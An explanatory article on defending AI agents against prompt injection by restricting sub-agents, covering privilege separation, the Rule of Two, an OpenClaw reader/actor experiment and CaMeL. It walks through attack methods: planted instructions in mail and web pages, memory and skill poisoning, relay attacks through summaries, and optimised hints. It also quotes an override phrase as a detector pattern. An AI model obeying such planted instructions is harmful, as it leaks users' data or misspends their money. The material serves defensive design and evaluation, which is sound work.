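# Limiting the damage of prompt injection by restricting AI sub-agents

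## Prompt injection, sub-agents and the reach of a hijacked agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes an instruction into material that the software will read, such as a web page, an email or a bug report, so that the model follows it as if it came from the user, who is usually the victim. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user gets a model to produce output that embarrasses its vendor.

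A chatbot that follows a planted instruction gives a bad answer, but an AI agent that follows one may send mail, delete files or spend money. Many agents now hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which suggests a way to limit the harm. A sub-agent with almost no permissions can read the untrusted text, while the agent that holds the permissions never sees it. How much this protects against an attack depends on what the sub-agent may do and what it may send back.

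### How an agent works and where the instruction gets in

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. A tool is a software function the model can call, such as one that searches the mailbox, opens a file, fetches a page or makes a payment. The model writes a request for a tool, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model processes at each step. The model then uses the longer context to choose its next step, and the loop continues until it determines that the task is finished.

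In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) express the weak point as a formula. The model computes *F*(*p* || *d*), where *F* is the model, *p* is the instructions, *d* is the outside data, and || joins the two strings end to end. The result is a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, in which the user's request and a stranger's text are tokens of the same kind. It helps to put markers around the data or tell the model to ignore orders found there, but the markers and warnings are also text in that sequence, and the model may disregard them.

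Researchers call prompt injection *indirect* when the instruction arrives through outside data. The attacker then needs no access to the conversation. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, the attacker only has to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, email, document or database record. Untrusted input therefore means any content that someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered. This includes customer reviews on a reputable shop's site, and a company's own bug tracker if the public can file reports there.

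### Injections in the wild, and why designers expect some to succeed

Planted instructions are already on the public web, and most of them are crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages, drawn from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses in the Common Crawl archive and from two scanning services. About 70 per cent were in parts of a page that a browser never displays. The largest group was meant to make crawlers produce garbage. Thousands more were defensive, placed by site owners to stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted text, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden system instructions. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance with the injections peaked at 8 per cent, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page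 kept its structure.

In Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), threat analysts scanned several editions of the same archive. They too found little sophistication, but the injections they classed as malicious increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Both teams looked for known phrases on public pages, so neither would catch a carefully worded instruction in an email to one company's accounts department. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten payloads found by the security firm Forcepoint, including one aimed at agents with saved payment details. Forcepoint's researcher Mayur Sewani considers a browser AI low-risk if it can only summarise, but a high-impact target if it can send emails or process payments.

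Attacks that researchers build for tests succeed far more often than those found on the average web page. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal. The 2026 survey cites benchmarks with rates above 60 per cent across leading models, and an evaluation of production coding agents with rates of 50 to 80 per cent. Newer models may well resist those particular injections better, but a determined attacker will switch to new ones.

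That last point is the main reason designers still plan for failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examines *adaptive* attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence they have to beat. According to McKerchar's summary in *Inside the lethal trifecta* (2026), a post for the security company Sophos, human testers got past all 12 defences studied. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) still describes prompt injection as a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", and McKerchar advises designers to assume that the model will be compromised and to contain the consequences.

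### What a parent hands to a helper

The parent agent is the one that holds the user's task and gives parts of it to others; some developers call it an orchestrator. A sub-agent, or helper, is an agent that the parent starts for one part of the task, with its own context and its own set of tools. Four things can travel down from parent to helper:

- the text of the task, such as "find out whether this supplier delivers to Norway";
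- tools, which may be all of the parent's or a chosen few;
- credentials, meaning the passwords and access tokens that let a tool act in somebody's name;
- context, such as earlier messages, files or notes that the parent thinks relevant.

It is easy to overlook that a parent agent gives a helper private data when it pastes the user's correspondence into the task, even if the helper has no access to the mailbox. Credentials can also be too broad. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there. For example, a helper that only needs to read an invoice may receive a token that also permits paying it.

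An agent's *authority* is everything it can do or read through its tools, credentials, files and network access. A helper returns its result to the agent that called it, and the *return channel* is the form that result may take. This channel can be as wide as free text of any length or as narrow as a single yes or no.

### The two parts of the blast radius

The blast radius of a hijacked agent is all the harm it can cause, whether directly with its own authority or through other agents that act on its output. McKerchar describes the second route as cross-agent injection, where one agent's output carries the planted instruction into the context of another agent, which may have more power. Output that contains no instruction can also cause harm if it includes a false fact and someone acts on it.

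In an invented example, the owner of a small print shop has an assistant that can read and send her mail, open her business files and pay from the firm's account. She asks it to check whether a supplier still sells a certain ink and, if so, to pay the 40-euro deposit on her open order. The assistant starts a helper to read the supplier's web page. Somebody has planted an instruction on that page, and the helper follows it. The damage depends on two choices the assistant's designer made earlier.

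| Helper's tools | Helper's reply | What the hijacked helper can do itself | What the parent may do because of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the parent's | Free text | Send mail, open files, pay anyone | Follow an instruction in the report, using all its own tools |
| All of the parent's | Yes or no | Send mail, open files, pay anyone | Pay or withhold the 40 euros on a false answer |
| None | Free text | Nothing except write its report | Follow an instruction in the report, using all its own tools |
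| None | Yes or no | Nothing except choose its answer | Pay or withhold the 40 euros on a false answer |

Restricting a sub-agent's reply to "yes" or "no" gains very little if it keeps its tools, because a hijacked sub-agent may have already sent a payment by the time it replies. Removing its tools but letting it reply in free text helps more, but mostly shifts the danger to the parent agent. The attack is then harder, because the sub-agent must pass on the attacker's instruction and the parent must follow it. If both happen, the loss is as large as if the sub-agent had held the payment tool itself.

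If the sub-agent has no tools and can reply with only one word, the most an attacker can achieve is a 40-euro deposit paid to a supplier the owner chose herself, for ink that the supplier may no longer stock. Jacob and colleagues explain that a true-or-false value cannot carry a command. Their threat model excludes attacks that merely mislead an agent with wrong data, since the agent is still doing the task it received. A one-word reply can still be false, but the harm is limited to the worse of the two actions the parent had already planned. In the print shop, that means losing a small sum. If the parent had asked "is this attachment safe to run?", a false "yes" could let the attacker take over the whole machine, so the wording of the question matters to the defence as much as the format of the answer.

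"No tools" should also mean that the helper can't fetch the page itself, since fetching gives it a way to reach the outside world. Willison notes that any tool able to make a web request can pass information to an attacker, even if it only loads an image. A helper that can fetch pages and has the owner's correspondence in its context can therefore leak that correspondence. It is safer for ordinary software to fetch the one page and give the helper the text.

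These restrictions reduce what researchers call *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes when nobody is attacking it. For example, a helper that can only answer yes or no can't report that the ink now comes in a different cartridge or that the supplier has moved, which the owner might have wanted to know. Much of the design work on helpers is finding a return channel that is wide enough to be useful but too narrow to carry an instruction.

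### Older ideas behind the design

Computer security had most of the relevant ideas long before language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* stated the rule of *least privilege*, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. The limit works even if nobody predicted the error, so a designer who applies the rule to a sub-agent does not need to predict the wording of an injection. The rule applies directly to the first part of the blast radius. On its own, it does less to limit the second, because a parent agent may need all its tools and still use them on bad advice.

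That other problem also has a classic case, which Hardy (1988) describes in *The Confused Deputy*. The "nearly true" story is set at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user supplied only the name, but the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

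Hardy argued that the compiler went wrong because it held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. A parent agent that reads a helper's free-text report is in much the same position. It acts with the user's authority on text that a stranger may have written, and every check on its credentials will pass. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would have written debugging output only through a capability the user supplied, and this user had none for the billing file.

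*Privilege separation* divides a system so that the part exposed to attackers does not hold the authority. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied this to OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, in which a single exploitable bug could give an attacker control of the whole machine. They split it into a privileged parent process and an unprivileged child that handles all data from the network. Until the user has logged in, the child runs under an otherwise unused identity and can access only an empty directory. It must send a request to the parent for anything that needs privilege. The parent checks each request against a table of what is allowed at that stage and shuts down if the request is not listed. The parent also keeps the machine's private key and gives the child only signatures made with it. Provos and colleagues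 found that the split fully contained earlier OpenSSH bugs that had led to system compromise. They also warned that the interface between the two processes can itself be attacked.

The same division now appears in agent design. A *quarantined agent* reads the untrusted input and has no tools that could do harm, while a *privileged agent* chooses and carries out the consequential actions. In the strict form, the privileged agent never receives the content of the quarantined agent's output. Willison's Dual LLM pattern is the simplest example. The analogy with OpenSSH weakens if free text can pass between the agents. The OpenSSH parent receives a numbered request type and looks it up in a table, but a language model that receives a paragraph has to interpret it, and prompt injection exploits that same process of interpretation.

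### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two recent rules of thumb help designers see when an agent's authority has become dangerous. One is Willison's *lethal trifecta*, the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a planted instruction to collect private data and send it to an attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this. Willison directs the advice at people who combine tools themselves, since a vendor can fix a vulnerability in its own product but can't control which tools its customers combine it with. He has little faith in products that promise to detect 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

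Meta built its Agents Rule of Two partly on the trifecta. Until research can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it covers deleted files and unwanted payments as well as leaks. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot restart with an empty context, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its user. The designer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to sensitive data, or have a person approve each draft to an unfamiliar address. Meta says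 the rule supplements least privilege and concedes that a compliant design can still fail, for instance when a user approves an action without reading the warning.

Delegating the reading of untrustworthy text to a helper does not satisfy either rule if the helper reports back in free text. The print shop's assistant would have all three properties before any helper started if it read incoming mail, since anyone can write to the owner, so suppose that in this session it opens no mail or files from outsiders. The helper, which has no tools, has only [A], and the assistant has only [B] and [C], so each passes when counted alone. But the helper's report is itself untrustworthy input, and the assistant has all three properties once it reads it. An agent that reads free text from another agent with [A] must therefore be counted as having [A] too.

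Under either rule, an agent that can start a sub-agent with network access counts as having network access itself. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. A poisoned web page led the main agent to gather credentials and code from the user's workspace, and a browser sub-agent then sent the data out.

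## An email assistant split into a reader and a sender

Email is a natural place to try the split between a quarantined agent and a privileged one, because anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the assistant, and the assistant can usually send mail in its owner's name. In March, Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested the split on 649 attacks that had already succeeded against a single-agent assistant. One agent read the mail, another held the tool for sending it, and messages between them had to follow a fixed format. None of the attacks worked against this setup, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it would stop every attack.

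OpenClaw is open-source software for running a personal AI agent on the owner's computer. Wang, Tu and colleagues report in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) that it had more than 220,000 deployed instances in early 2026. It has full access to the machine and to services such as Gmail and the payment company Stripe. As *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) points out, it therefore has all three properties that an agent should not combine under Meta's Rule of Two.

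### The two agents and their tools

Cheng and Tsao call their two agents the reader and the actor. The reader passes its output to the actor. Neither agent is the other's parent, but the reader does the job of a quarantined helper.

The reader receives the raw emails and has a single tool, which stores a summary. The actor never sees the raw emails. It has three tools, which fetch the waiting summary, send email, and store the result. OpenClaw enforces these tool lists outside the model, so the reader can't send a message even if it follows malicious instructions in an email.

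In the full design, the reader writes its summary as JSON, a text format made of labelled fields. The fields are the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. A small program called a validator then searches the summary for email addresses, fragments of tool-call syntax and stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". During the experiment, the validator only logged what it found and let every summary through, so it did not affect the results.

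The return channel is still quite wide. The body summary and the action items hold free text, and the actor reads both.

### From 461,640 submissions to 649 attacks

The attacks come from a public competition that Abdelnabi, Fay, Salem and colleagues describe in *LLMail-Inject* (2025). (Cheng and Tsao credit it to Greshake and colleagues, who wrote an earlier paper on indirect injection.) Contestants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message its user had not asked for. They could revise an attack after seeing it fail, and they faced different combinations of scenario, model and defence. In each combination, though, the same assistant read the mail and could send it, so the contestants learned to beat that arrangement.

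The competition had four scenarios. In the simplest, the assistant summarises two emails, one of them from the attacker. The second has ten emails, and the third also has ten but uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the mailbox for relevant messages and adds them to the model's context. In these three scenarios, the attacker tries to make the assistant send an unauthorised email to an address the attacker chooses. The fourth uses the same retrieval set-up, but the email must also contain a budget figure from the user's correspondence.

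Contestants made 461,640 submissions. Cheng and Tsao started with 41,173 first-phase submissions that they count as successes. Removing duplicates left 22,899 payloads, of which 649 (2.83 per cent) succeeded against a single OpenClaw agent running OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The success rate was lowest in the two-email scenario, at 1.46 per cent, and highest in the third scenario, at 7.13 per cent.

Cheng and Tsao attribute the low rate to better training, since the competition's models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini, were older and weaker. Training may explain part of the difference, but the set-up also changed. The competition's assistant had only one tool, for sending email, while an OpenClaw agent has a wider range. The rate also varied about fivefold between scenarios with the same model, so gpt-5-mini's 2.83 per cent depends on the scenarios tested as well as the model.

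### Results in the four configurations

Cheng and Tsao then ran the 649 attacks against three defended versions: a single agent with JSON output, two agents passing free text, and two agents passing JSON. The fourth configuration, the undefended agent, has an attack success rate of 100 per cent because they chose the attacks that had succeeded against it.

| Scenario | Attacks that beat the single agent | Successes with JSON alone | Successes with two agents alone | Successes with both |
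|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Ten emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Ten emails, with retrieval | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Theft of a budget figure | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 649 (100%) | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 (0%) |

Requiring JSON output was least effective against data theft, where 28.3 per cent of the attacks still worked. An agent that must fill in a form but can also send email may still send the email an attacker asks for.

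### Why the agent that reads outside text is the main risk

The gap between 92 successes and 2 supports a more general argument for first restricting the agent that reads outside text. Planted instructions arrive in that text, and if the agent follows one, the attacker can use every tool the agent has. Giving the reader a tool therefore risks giving it to anyone who can write to the inbox. An agent that can make payments but reads only what its owner writes has more authority, but outsiders can't directly send it instructions.

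*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes this argument. It compares an agent with a reference version that follows a plan written from the user's request alone. The agent is "relatively secure" if it gives an attacker nothing that the reference version would not also give. In one example, Alice asks for a summary of an email. Her agent looks up her account number and then reads the email, which contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. The plan written from Alice's request does not involve fetching anything, so the reference version leaks nothing and any leak is the language model's fault.

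The paper's remedy is a *fence*, a monitor outside the model that withdraws tools once the agent has read something untrusted. If the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection can call at the first untrusted read, the agent is relatively secure whatever the model does with the text, provided that each injection is a single tool call. But a fenced email assistant could read a customer's question and then be unable to answer it. Cheng and Tsao's design keeps the send tool available in the actor, but lets a summary of the untrusted text reach the actor.

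OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* recommends a similar split, in which a reader agent with its tools disabled summarises untrusted content for the main agent. The operator has to set this up. OpenClaw can give each incoming Gmail message a separate session, which keeps conversations apart but leaves the agent with all its usual tools. Messaging between agents is also on by default for every pair, so a reader that keeps its messaging tool could write directly to a more powerful agent. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, helpers that an agent starts for one job get no message or session tools by default and report to the agent that requested them. Any further restrictions are up to the operator.

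### Helpers that read only trusted text

A helper that never reads outside text can still be misused by an outsider if its parent has followed a planted instruction. The parent can then pass on the attacker's instruction as an ordinary task, and the helper has no reason to treat it as suspicious. The browser sub-agent in the Antigravity demonstration was in this position. Denying such a helper network access would prevent a leak, but limiting what it reads would not.

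Contaminated files and memory are another route. OpenClaw keeps learned facts and preferences in a file called MEMORY.md, its personality and rules in several other files, and its skills in a folder that may contain executable code. It loads these files at the start of every session. In a case study in *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), an injection makes the agent add an invented rule to MEMORY.md, and the rule still affects its behaviour after the original message is gone. The attacker may not need special access. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites work in which ordinary users poisoned an agent's memory just by sending it queries.

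Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a live OpenClaw connected to real Gmail and Stripe accounts. In most of their tests, they planted content in one session and triggered the harmful action with a prompt in another. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. Averaged over four models, the success rate was 24.6 per cent with clean files. It rose to 74.4 per cent with poisoned memory, 68.3 per cent with poisoned skills and 64.3 per cent with poisoned identity files. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 10 per cent to between 33 and 55 per cent, depending on what they had poisoned.

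These figures are better evidence of what contaminated files can do than of how often an email could contaminate them, because Wang and colleagues changed the memory and identity files by prompting the agent directly and installed the malicious skills themselves. When they told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before editing its memory or identity files, the success rate of attempts to contaminate those files fell from 87 to 5 per cent, but nearly all legitimate updates stopped too.

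Memory poisoning makes it harder to say what counts as trusted text. If an agent that reads strangers' mail can write to a file, that file is untrusted input for every agent that later loads it. Cheng and Tsao's reader limits this risk because it can write only a summary. But restricting only the reader doesn't protect against a malicious skill that the owner installed, so helpers that read only trusted text should also have only the permissions they need.

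### What 0 out of 649 can establish

Cheng and Tsao report that separating the agents improved security 323-fold, but that figure depends on a baseline attack success rate of 100 per cent for the single agent. They selected 649 attacks that had succeeded against the single agent once and did not run them against it again. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so an email that works on one run may fail on the next. Some of the 649 would probably have failed on a second run even with no defence.

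If all 22,899 payloads were equally good, each with a 2.83 per cent chance of success, running the 649 that succeeded against the undefended agent a second time would produce about 18 successes. The undefended agent would then seem to have stopped 97 per cent of them. But some payloads are stronger than others, and the first run would have picked out more of the strong ones, so the expected number of repeat successes is higher than 18. Two separate agents let through only 2, which is hard to put down to luck.

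The run with JSON alone gives a better estimate. In that run, 92 attacks succeeded against a single agent, and presumably at least as many would have succeeded without JSON. On that assumption, separating the agents cut successes by a factor of at least 46. The benefit of JSON on a single agent is much less certain, because nobody knows how far the count would have fallen from 649 if the agent had been rerun without JSON.

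The zero also has a margin of error. If each attack has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all 649 fail is (1 − *p*)^649, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/649, or 0.46 per cent. This is an example of the *rule of three*, which says that when an event never happens in *n* trials, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. A true success rate of 0.46 per cent is therefore compatible with the result, and at that rate an attacker who sent a thousand similar emails could expect four or five to work.

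The upper limit is higher for any single scenario. For the 173 attempts to steal the budget figure, it is 1.7 per cent, so the data don't support Cheng and Tsao's statement that isolation blocks such theft "categorically". The calculation also treats the attacks as independent. Contestants who revise their own emails tend to produce similar attacks, and if that happened here, the 649 emails provide less evidence than 649 unrelated ones would.

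It is also unclear whether JSON adds anything once the agents are separate, since only 2 attacks succeeded without it and none with it. If the true rate were 2 in 649 with or without JSON, a run with no successes would occur about one time in seven. Cheng and Tsao also convert their results into rates for all 22,899 payloads, which gives 0.009 per cent for two agents. This assumes that the 22,250 payloads that failed against the single agent would also fail against the pair, which they did not test.

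### What got into the summaries

The full pipeline had a leak rate of 63.7 per cent, meaning that about 413 of the 649 injections left traces in the reader's summary. The count is rough because the validator would flag a harmless email address and miss an instruction in unfamiliar words. Still, in hundreds of runs the actor had access to the send tool and probably had some of the attacker's material in its context, but it did not send the email.

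Cheng and Tsao explain this by the loss of persuasive framing. An email written to sound urgent and authoritative becomes a plain entry in a form, which the actor treats as information. That is plausible, but it depends on how one model reacts to a certain kind of text, whereas the reader can't send mail no matter how the model behaves. The experiment thus combines a hard limit on the reader's own actions with good test results for how the actor handles the reader's output.

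Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that attacks written for the format could worsen that record. The action items are an obvious target. Suppose the print shop's owner receives an email that asks her to send this year's price list to a new address for the accountant. A reader working as intended might list the request as an action item, in neutral language that doesn't look like an attack, and an actor whose job is to deal with action items might carry it out.

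### Usefulness, and attackers who know the design

Cheng and Tsao report no utility figure. The task in their test is to summarise mail or look something up in it, so the actor has no legitimate reason to send anything. An actor that never sent email would also have scored zero. A real assistant has to answer people, and the names, dates and addresses it needs are in emails that strangers wrote. If a stricter deployment's validator rejected every summary containing an email address, the assistant would have trouble replying to a new customer.

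Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tested a similar split for fixing software bugs, measuring both its utility and its resistance to adaptive attacks. Their Explore Agent reads the bug report, which a stranger may have filed, and passes hints of up to 100 characters to a Safe Agent. The Safe Agent can change the code but never sees the report. Its prompt includes a warning about hints, and a detector blocks hints that look suspicious.

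The experiment used 232 bug-fixing tasks and the model GPT-5.2. A single undefended agent completed 61.2 per cent of the tasks and followed 97 per cent of the planted instructions. When the two agents could not communicate, no attack worked, but the pair completed no tasks. With short hints, the pair completed 62.5 per cent of the tasks, and the fixed attacks still never succeeded. The split roughly doubled the cost per task. A narrow text channel can evidently preserve utility in this kind of work. The method did worse on a set of tasks in the messaging program Slack, where another model's utility fell from 90.5 to 66.7 per cent.

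Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design. They used an automated method to refine hints over 100 rounds to find the wording most likely to make the Safe Agent delete a file or write a secret code into one. They then added an instruction to the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy such a hint word for word, and it complied every time. The Safe Agent resisted all the hints when it had to choose only its next step. Over whole tasks, though, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 (4.7 per cent). None of those 11 attacks succeeded again when each was rerun five times, so chance played a part. An attacker who can file as many bug reports as they like could still succeed by trying repeatedly.

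The 4.7 per cent rate comes from a different task, model and set of safeguards, so it can't be applied to email. But it is ten times the 0.46 per cent upper limit for Cheng and Tsao's design, and it was measured on a system that no fixed attack beat. The rule of three covers only attacks like those in the sample, which in the OpenClaw test were emails written to fool a single agent. An attacker targeting the relay would tell the reader exactly what to put in the summary, in words chosen to work on the actor. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when they allowed longer hints, and Cheng and Tsao describe no limit on the length of a summary. Limiting replies to numbers and choices from a fixed list would leave no room for such wording, but would also give the actor much less information about the mail.

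## How CaMeL plans before anything untrusted is read

In Cheng and Tsao's email assistant, the actor still had to read what the reader wrote, so an attacker could reach the actor through the reader. An older design, which Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), lets the parent pass a helper's text along without reading it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, built on that design with a system called CaMeL. In CaMeL, the parent writes its whole plan before any model reads untrusted text, and ordinary software checks the values in that plan before a tool uses them.

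### Variables the parent can pass on but not read

Willison's pattern puts a controller, which is ordinary software, between a privileged model and a quarantined one. The controller runs the privileged model's tool calls, stores the results as variables, and gives that model only the variables' names.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the answer as $VAR2, and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name $VAR2, and the controller fills in the text on the user's screen. If the email contains an order to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything.

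The return channel can carry free text of any length because the parent does not read it. Willison allows one exception. The controller may show the privileged model an answer after checking that it is on a fixed list of categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text into the privileged model's context removes the protection. Untrusted text can also deceive the user who reads it. In one of his examples, the assistant tells the user to paste an encoded copy of their private data into a website in return for a picture of a monkey.

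### An attacker can still choose the value

Debenedetti and colleagues found another weakness, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model can't read the notes, so it has the quarantined model extract both. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document to whatever address the variable holds.

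The user wanted every tool call in this attack. Security researchers distinguish *control flow*, which is the choice and order of the actions, from *data flow*, which is the movement of values between them. The Dual LLM pattern protects the control flow, but an attacker can still succeed by changing a value in the data flow, such as a recipient's address.

### From a request to a checked program

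CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", first has the privileged model turn the request into a program. The model sees the request and descriptions of the available tools, but no files, messages or web pages. It writes in a restricted form of Python, a language that current models already write well. For Bob's document, a simplified program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
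name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

This program calls the quarantined model like a function, giving it text and getting back a value. The program can also require the value to be in a certain format, such as an email address.

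An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and attaches tags called capabilities to each value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tags record the value's *sources* (where it came from) and its *readers* (who may see it). They are information for a later check, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which grant a right to use something. A value derived from another inherits its sources, so the interpreter still treats the address as coming from the notes after the quarantined model has extracted it.

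Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for sending email might require that the recipient already have permission to read the attachment. If the policy denies the call, the system can ask the user to approve it.

### The same request with and without an injection

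Suppose the attacker adds two orders to the notes: send the document to the attacker's address, and forward the user's whole mailbox there too.

| Step | Ordinary notes | Notes with the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program | Five lines, based on the request | The same five lines |
| Extract the address | Bob's address | The attacker's address |
| Fetch the document | A file that Bob may read | The same file |
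| Check the policy | Bob is a permitted reader | The attacker is not a permitted reader |
| Send the email | The document goes to Bob | The interpreter blocks the email or asks the user |

The order to forward the mailbox has no effect because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The false address gets past these restrictions, and only the policy stops it.

The policy can't rely on the address's origin alone, because the true and false addresses both come from the same notes. It needs information the attacker can't edit, such as the document's sharing list or the user's address book. If Bob works for another company and isn't in either list, the system has to ask the user even when the notes are genuine. The user then has to check whether the address is right.

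An attacker could instead leave Bob's address alone and change the document's name in the notes. If the new name belongs to another file that Bob may read, the policy allows the email and Bob gets the wrong document, because the policy doesn't check whether the file is the one the user meant to send. This does much less harm than sending a file to a stranger.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes this kind of guarantee mathematically. Its example uses a stricter policy, which requires both the subject and body of an email to be trusted. If an email passes that check, changing the untrusted input could not have changed its subject or body. This property, called *noninterference*, holds only if the system labels values correctly.

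### What the AgentDojo results show

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. Its attacks are instructions planted in tool results. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) summarise CaMeL's published results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, a June preprint by the security company LaunchSafe. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. No attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

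The lack of successful attacks is stronger evidence here than it was for the OpenClaw pair, because CaMeL's control flow doesn't depend on how a model reacts to an email. Even a persuasive email can't add a line to a program that already exists. An adaptive attacker would have to exploit the values, the policies or mistakes in the labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested defences of this type against attacks that weren't designed for them. They ran a small adaptive test on another such system, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent withstood the attack, but they used a weak model and only one hand-written attack, so the result is only weak evidence about CaMeL.

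The loss of utility may be modest partly because AgentDojo's tasks are short and so fairly easy to plan in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that CaMeL's programs for the benchmark average 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches.

The loss was larger in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, where Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 tasks involving industrial equipment. Several agents divided the work, and each ran CaMeL. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem to cope better with planning before they read untrusted data.

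Small models may not be able to work with CaMeL at all. *CapLite* (2026) describes a banking task in which an undefended agent using Qwen3-8B sent money to the attacker. With CaMeL, the agent did not send the money, but it stopped with an empty answer.

### Tasks that resist planning in advance

Some tasks can't be planned in advance because the steps are listed in the untrusted text. If the print shop's owner asks her assistant to "do whatever the landlord's email asks", the privileged model can't write the program without reading the email, and reading it would end the model's separation from untrusted text. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of the Dual LLM approach.

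More often, the agent discovers partway through that it needs another step. If an ordinary agent learns from a supplier's page that an ink is now sold elsewhere, it can visit the other supplier. A CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that possibility. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failures in their tests to this problem.

The privileged model must also know the format of a tool's output before seeing any, so CaMeL's original developers and a later team both added detailed descriptions of the outputs. Even then, the model can't notice a strange result. In several trials, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the parent's program continued as normal.

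Branches can make up for some of this. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, where almost every step depends on what the screen shows. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another quarantined call compares the description with the expected state in the plan. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and many branches never ran.

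On 60 tasks, the added checks and planning instructions raised the number completed within three attempts from 11 to 35. On another 109 tasks, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the protected version succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time on one attempt and 56.9 per cent of the time on at least one of five. In practice, reaching the second figure requires picking out the successful attempt, which the benchmark's scoring software can do but a user may not be able to.

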